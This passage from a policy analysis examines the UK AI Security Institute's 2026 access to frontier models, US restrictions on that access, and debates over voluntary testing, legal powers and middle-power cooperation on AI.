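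Narayan named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's new Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so this example did not show that those two companies had resumed sending AISI their models.

Asked by Bloomberg how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit). He was nevertheless "very confident", based on "the conversations we've had", that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. The reports of the reversal mention no written agreement, and Britain would have little to appeal to if the US government changed its mind again.

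### What AISI has tested since

AISI's published work shows that it has had access to several of the autumn's leading models, but rarely shows whether it had them before release:

- **GPT-6 Astra:** AISI tested it before release, and on 28 September published a report on its behaviour in simulations.
- **Gemini 4 Argon:** Tests were under way by 12 October.
- **Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5:** AISI ran both in its inquiry into the July incident, which it published on 23 October.
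- **GPT-6.2 Astra:** This was one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, in results that AISI published on 1 December.

The inquiry shows that Anthropic had given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 within about seven weeks of its release. In the September episode, then, the Institute missed the chance to test the model before launch but was not shut out permanently. Its publications up to 26 October include no separate evaluation of Mythos 5.1's hacking ability, the kind of report that made Mythos Preview famous in April.

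A seven-week delay is tolerable for research but does more harm when the purpose is to warn people. AISI published its April results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and ministers were using them to advise businesses within another two days. If AISI first sees a model weeks after its release, the developer can't use its findings to fix problems before launch, and companies get their warning later.

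### What voluntary access has been worth

Under the voluntary arrangements, Britain saw most of the important models of 2026, several of them before release. Both American interventions ended, the one in June after 19 days and the one in the autumn within weeks of the first public report. Developers also had their own reason to cooperate, because AISI found weaknesses they wanted to fix.

But AISI had no right to access any of these models. In June the American government used a legal order. In September, as far as anyone has reported, it only made a request, and British officials could only lobby in response.

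Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. If a developer preferred not to submit a model, a British law could make testing a condition of selling it in Britain. Such a law would not help much against an American export order, because a company that could not legally show its model to British testers would have to keep it out of Britain, and AISI would still not see it.

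Narayan did not propose such a law on 12 October, but he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in his plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

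## Whether testing skill gives a middle power influence

Kendall's proposal in April and Burnham's plans for the G20 both assume that companies and other governments will give Britain something in return for good testing. Think tanks, MPs and campaigners disagree about whether they will and what else a country in Britain's position would need. The question is difficult partly because influence can mean several things. AISI has some influence when a developer fixes a fault that AISI found, or when an ally copies its methods. Persuading a superpower to accept limits on its own companies is much harder, and a reputation for testing might not be enough to do it, even if it brings the smaller kinds of influence.

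### Britain as an indispensable partner

Applied to AI security, Kendall's argument that Britain could become indispensable needs four premises:

1. AISI tests advanced models better than most other organisations do.
2. Developers and governments need those tests.
3. They could not easily get equally good tests elsewhere.
4. To keep AISI's help, they will agree to things Britain wants, such as early access.

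The first two claims are well supported. AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Several other national institutes use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits AISI with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

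The third premise is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and private companies such as Irregular test the same models. But AISI has the rarer advantage of being a government body that sells no models, so people are more likely to believe it when it supports a developer's claims, as it partly did for Mythos Preview.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. A developer gains from sharing a model with AISI only if the value of finding what other testers would miss is greater than the drawbacks of giving AISI access, including delay, the risk of leaks and any trouble with the developer's own government. The most Britain could ask for in return is the difference between the two. AISI can increase the value by getting better at testing, but it has little control over the drawbacks, which the White House increased for OpenAI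 and Anthropic when it asked them to hold back new models.

The government's best reply is that access came back. Both companies also kept working with AISI during the autumn, which suggests that they value its findings, though apparently not enough to risk a quarrel with Washington.

A supplier that nobody can replace can also threaten to stop supplying. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Dan Howl of BCS told Martin that ASML has "the Hormuz strait on AI technology". AISI can't make a comparable threat. If it refused to test a model, the developer could release the model anyway, and Britain would know less about it. AISI also gives away much of its expertise, since Inspect is open-source and ministers have promised to teach allies AISI's methods. This may spread British standards, but it makes AISI easier to replace.

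### The objection from dependence

A tester that needs other people's models can work only as long as the owners allow it. According to The National, Labour MP Emily Darlington said Britain would not get access to "things they don't want us to have access to". Martin gives the example of the International Criminal Court, whose officials lost their email accounts and whose work stopped when Trump imposed sanctions on it.

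The political scientist Henry Farrell told Martin that smaller countries should build alternative supplies wherever they can and look for ways to push back under pressure. On this view, testing skill is too easy to ignore, and smaller countries need their own computing power, chips or models to have influence.

In 2026, countries with such assets had no better access than Britain, which is evidence against that view. The Netherlands has ASML, and Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory chips that the American industry needs, yet AISI received Mythos Preview for safety testing and none of their governments did. This evidence is limited because there is no public sign that any of these governments used its suppliers to demand access. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, advises them not to, since doing so would invite a confrontation.

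A country that owns computing power can also remain dependent on foreign suppliers. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and industry. Brookings reports that it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

The objection is strongest on the timing of access. A country that lost all early access could still buy closed models once they went on sale, with their safeguards on, and could download open-weight models, which are only months behind, without anyone's permission. It would lose a few months of warning about the most dangerous abilities. That warning matters a great deal to a bank with flaws to repair, and testing well can't guarantee it for Britain.

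In a July comment, Chatham House takes a position between the two sides. It calls AISI a strength to build on, but recommends adding assets that Britain controls: health data, electricity supply and enough domestic computing power to *run* AI in critical services. It does not recommend trying to build more than the United States or China.

Britain has already traded expertise for access once. In August it became the first foreign partner to get access to a Ukrainian AI laboratory's battlefield data, and offered research and technology in return, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). But Ukraine was at war and needed the help.

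### Sharing methods without sharing models

Burnham renewed Kendall's offer on 30 November, when he said he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. There is demand for it. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had just called for more international cooperation on testing new models. But although AISI can teach an ally how to test models, it can't give that ally an unreleased model to test.

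Testing methods alone give an ally little early warning, because it can't report a fault in a model it has never seen. AISI would have to share its findings, and how much it is allowed to share presumably depends on its private terms with developers. Canada may get some of these findings under its October agreement with Britain, though the public text does not mention unreleased models.

Testing skill has other uses that don't require early access to models. A country with AISI's methods can test open-weight models and check a product before a hospital or power company buys it. It can also search its own systems, as British government organisations did in the summer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect critical infrastructure to need *sovereign assurance*, meaning domestic firms that can evaluate AI systems to a high standard. They want AISI to help set the requirements and Britain's accreditation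 service to certify the firms.

Partners would therefore benefit, mostly by being better able to defend themselves. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly argues that earlier cyber crises showed middle powers to be stronger together.

It is less clear that Britain would gain influence over the countries it helped. Ten other countries have already set up institutes like AISI, often with British help, and once a partner has learned the methods it needs Britain less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's answer is to move on to unsolved problems, such as *verification* (checking that developers and governments keep to an agreement) and tracing what an AI agent has done and on whose behalf. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" on such subjects because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

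Research on verification is a better basis for influence than teaching existing methods, because an international agreement on AI would need verification and much of the research could be done without access to unreleased models. But the work would take skilled staff away from testing, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them.

### Pooling resources

Several think tanks start instead from the premise that no middle power can match the leaders alone. *Capability club*, which the European Council on Foreign Relations published before India's AI summit in February 2026, reports that the United States and China had about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. It also reports that the two countries together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries combined released 13.

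ECFR proposed that the EU start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would jointly research cheaper ways of building advanced AI and share their supercomputers. ECFR wanted the club to leave regulation until later because it believed most middle powers cared more about innovation. The support for the Norwegian and Finnish call in September showed that this premise is now out of date.

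Brookings calls its version *modular sovereignty*. Countries would pool what requires great scale, such as large training runs and computing power, and keep control of how they use AI at home. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and transport, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers care which country's law governs the supplier. They would also share testing, but the group would begin with Japan, South Korea and Europe, and Britain is among the countries that could join later. For each of these possible later members, Brookings mentions assets such as energy, research and capital markets, not skill at testing.

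Whether pooling could work depends heavily on money. Apart from AISI's budget, the figures here come from Brookings:

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies' possible AI investment | more than $700 billion | 2026 |
| What a credible middle-power effort would need | several hundred billion dollars | several years |
| The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", public and private money | €30 billion | several years |
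| Everything that EU public bodies buy | about €2 trillion | each year |
| AISI | £66 million | each year |

At the exchange rate Brookings uses, €30 billion is about $35 billion, or 5% of what the five companies may spend in 2026 alone. Brookings admits that the effort needs hundreds of billions and that public funds are likely to provide only tens of billions. It therefore proposes that governments also buy the group's products. If EU public bodies committed 1% of the €2 trillion they spend on purchases each year, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory programme. However, most of the €2 trillion pays for things unrelated to AI, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers. Brookings wants governments to rely on the security exceptions in those rules.

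Pooling testing is far cheaper. Ten institutes of AISI's size would cost £660 million a year, less than a tenth of the public money for the gigafactories. Middle powers could afford this now, but they would still need access to American models. Building rival models might remove that need, but they can't afford to do so at present.

Money would not be enough without an organisation to spend it. Brookings compares Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European attempt at a shared cloud and data system. Airbus had capital, responsibility for delivering a product and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Kendall's proposal for joint investment had no sum, project or committed partner, so it was much closer to Gaia-X.

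RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests starting smaller, with Britain and Canada combining expertise and standards to adopt existing AI faster. Chatham House's July comment similarly suggests that NATO members could agree on compatible cloud systems so that no supplier could lock them in, and neither plan requires anyone to catch up with the leaders in AI.

Chatham House (2026) took a harsher view in March. It argued that international coordination had failed because the economics and politics of AI made it "close to impossible", and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. The summer's model break-ins were a mild test of this idea. More governments made declarations afterwards, but the public texts created no binding duties. This is roughly what one would expect if the incidents were too small to change governments' interests.

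### The case for legal powers

Supporters of regulation doubt that influence is the right aim. A test protects the public only if somebody acts on the result, and under voluntary arrangements the developer decides whether to do so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Companies told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

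The committee wants a law in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a model's deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A legal right of access would remove that reason, which is an advantage of this arrangement that the committee could have emphasised more.

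The Ada Lovelace Institute has criticised the government on similar grounds. In a Lords debate in June, a peer quoted its description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute's policy lead, Nuala Polo, pointed out in October that even a duty to report AI incidents was only under consideration. She told ITPro that the duty might apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, but not to the companies whose models were used to carry it out.

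Some MPs want to go further. Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but the government did not back it and such bills rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Voluntary testing gives some protection, because developers have repaired weaknesses that AISI reported. But the critics are right that this protection ends where the developer's agreement ends, which may have happened in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

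A British law would also have limits. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could keep an untested model off the British market, but a hacker abroad could still use it against a British hospital. A developer might also leave a market of Britain's size rather than comply. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research told Martin that technology companies had repeatedly threatened to withdraw from countries that regulate them.

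The EU is in a stronger position. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, though it calls regulation without technology of one's own "dependence management". Despite the EU's size and laws, its cyber-security agency waited months for access to Mythos 5. That agency does not enforce the AI Act, so its experience is weak evidence of what a regulator could demand.

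The government's reply is that it intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would address the problem of jurisdiction and give companies less reason to leave. But an agreement could take years, and until then AISI would have no right to see any model. Britain could also pursue a law and an agreement at the same time. A law giving AISI access to models sold in Britain would be useful even if the talks failed, and the committee wants an international convention as well.

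### Staying close to Washington

There is also a serious case for the opposite strategy, in which Britain protects its relationship with Washington before anything else. The leading Western models and most of the computing power are in the United States. No group of middle powers can replace them soon, and the American government can decide who gets access. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) includes alignment among four approaches that could give a middle power more control over AI.

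Some evidence supports this view. Britain saw Mythos Preview when other allies did not, and its ministers ended the autumn dispute by talking to American officials.

But siding with Washington did not protect Britain. In 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI and changed the name of its institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes these steps as alignment with new American priorities. A year later, Washington nonetheless restricted access to new models twice. According to ECFR, the United States had already used its technological dominance to demand concessions from Britain on trade and regulation. Chatham House says the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Kendall had reaffirmed in April, was reportedly on hold by July.

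Supporters of alignment with the United States could answer that Britain was never fully aligned, since it kept its tax on digital services and banned under-16s from social media against American wishes. They could also say that a less friendly country would have waited longer to regain access. That is plausible, but it means that the concessions expected in return for access could keep growing and extend to areas unrelated to AI security.

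Few of the published analyses recommend that Britain choose against the United States. Chatham House says in a July comment that none of its proposals would displace the relationship, and objects only to relying on it alone. Brookings likewise expects middle powers to keep American suppliers and to cooperate with Washington on supply chains. It also expects Washington to react with hostility if they organise, perhaps by imposing licence conditions on advanced chips. Britain would have to decide how much of that risk to accept for a group that can't yet replace what Britain might lose.

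### Leading a group and brokering a deal

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski thinks Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China on board. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

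It is difficult to be both a group's leader and a broker, because a leader argues for the group's members while a broker has to be acceptable to everyone. Britain has already weakened one role to protect the other. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent" from the Norwegian and Finnish statement, whose signatories were all arguably middle powers. The defence partnership with the United States that Burnham announced in September may also make Britain look less neutral to China.

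People involved in the British plans seem to want both roles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, quotes one person who favours something like a "coalition of the willing" and another who says success would be a huge victory for middle powers. "Coalition of the willing" usually refers to the countries that support Ukraine, and after almost two years those countries have not put their planned security arrangements in place.

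The two roles are compatible as long as the work is technical. The network of AI institutes, which includes the United States, has already agreed on testing advice with Britain as coordinator. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and these could go to both allies and superpowers. Binding limits would bring the two roles into conflict. If the United States refused them, Britain could go ahead with the willing countries and risk its access to American models, or weaken the text until the United States could sign it.
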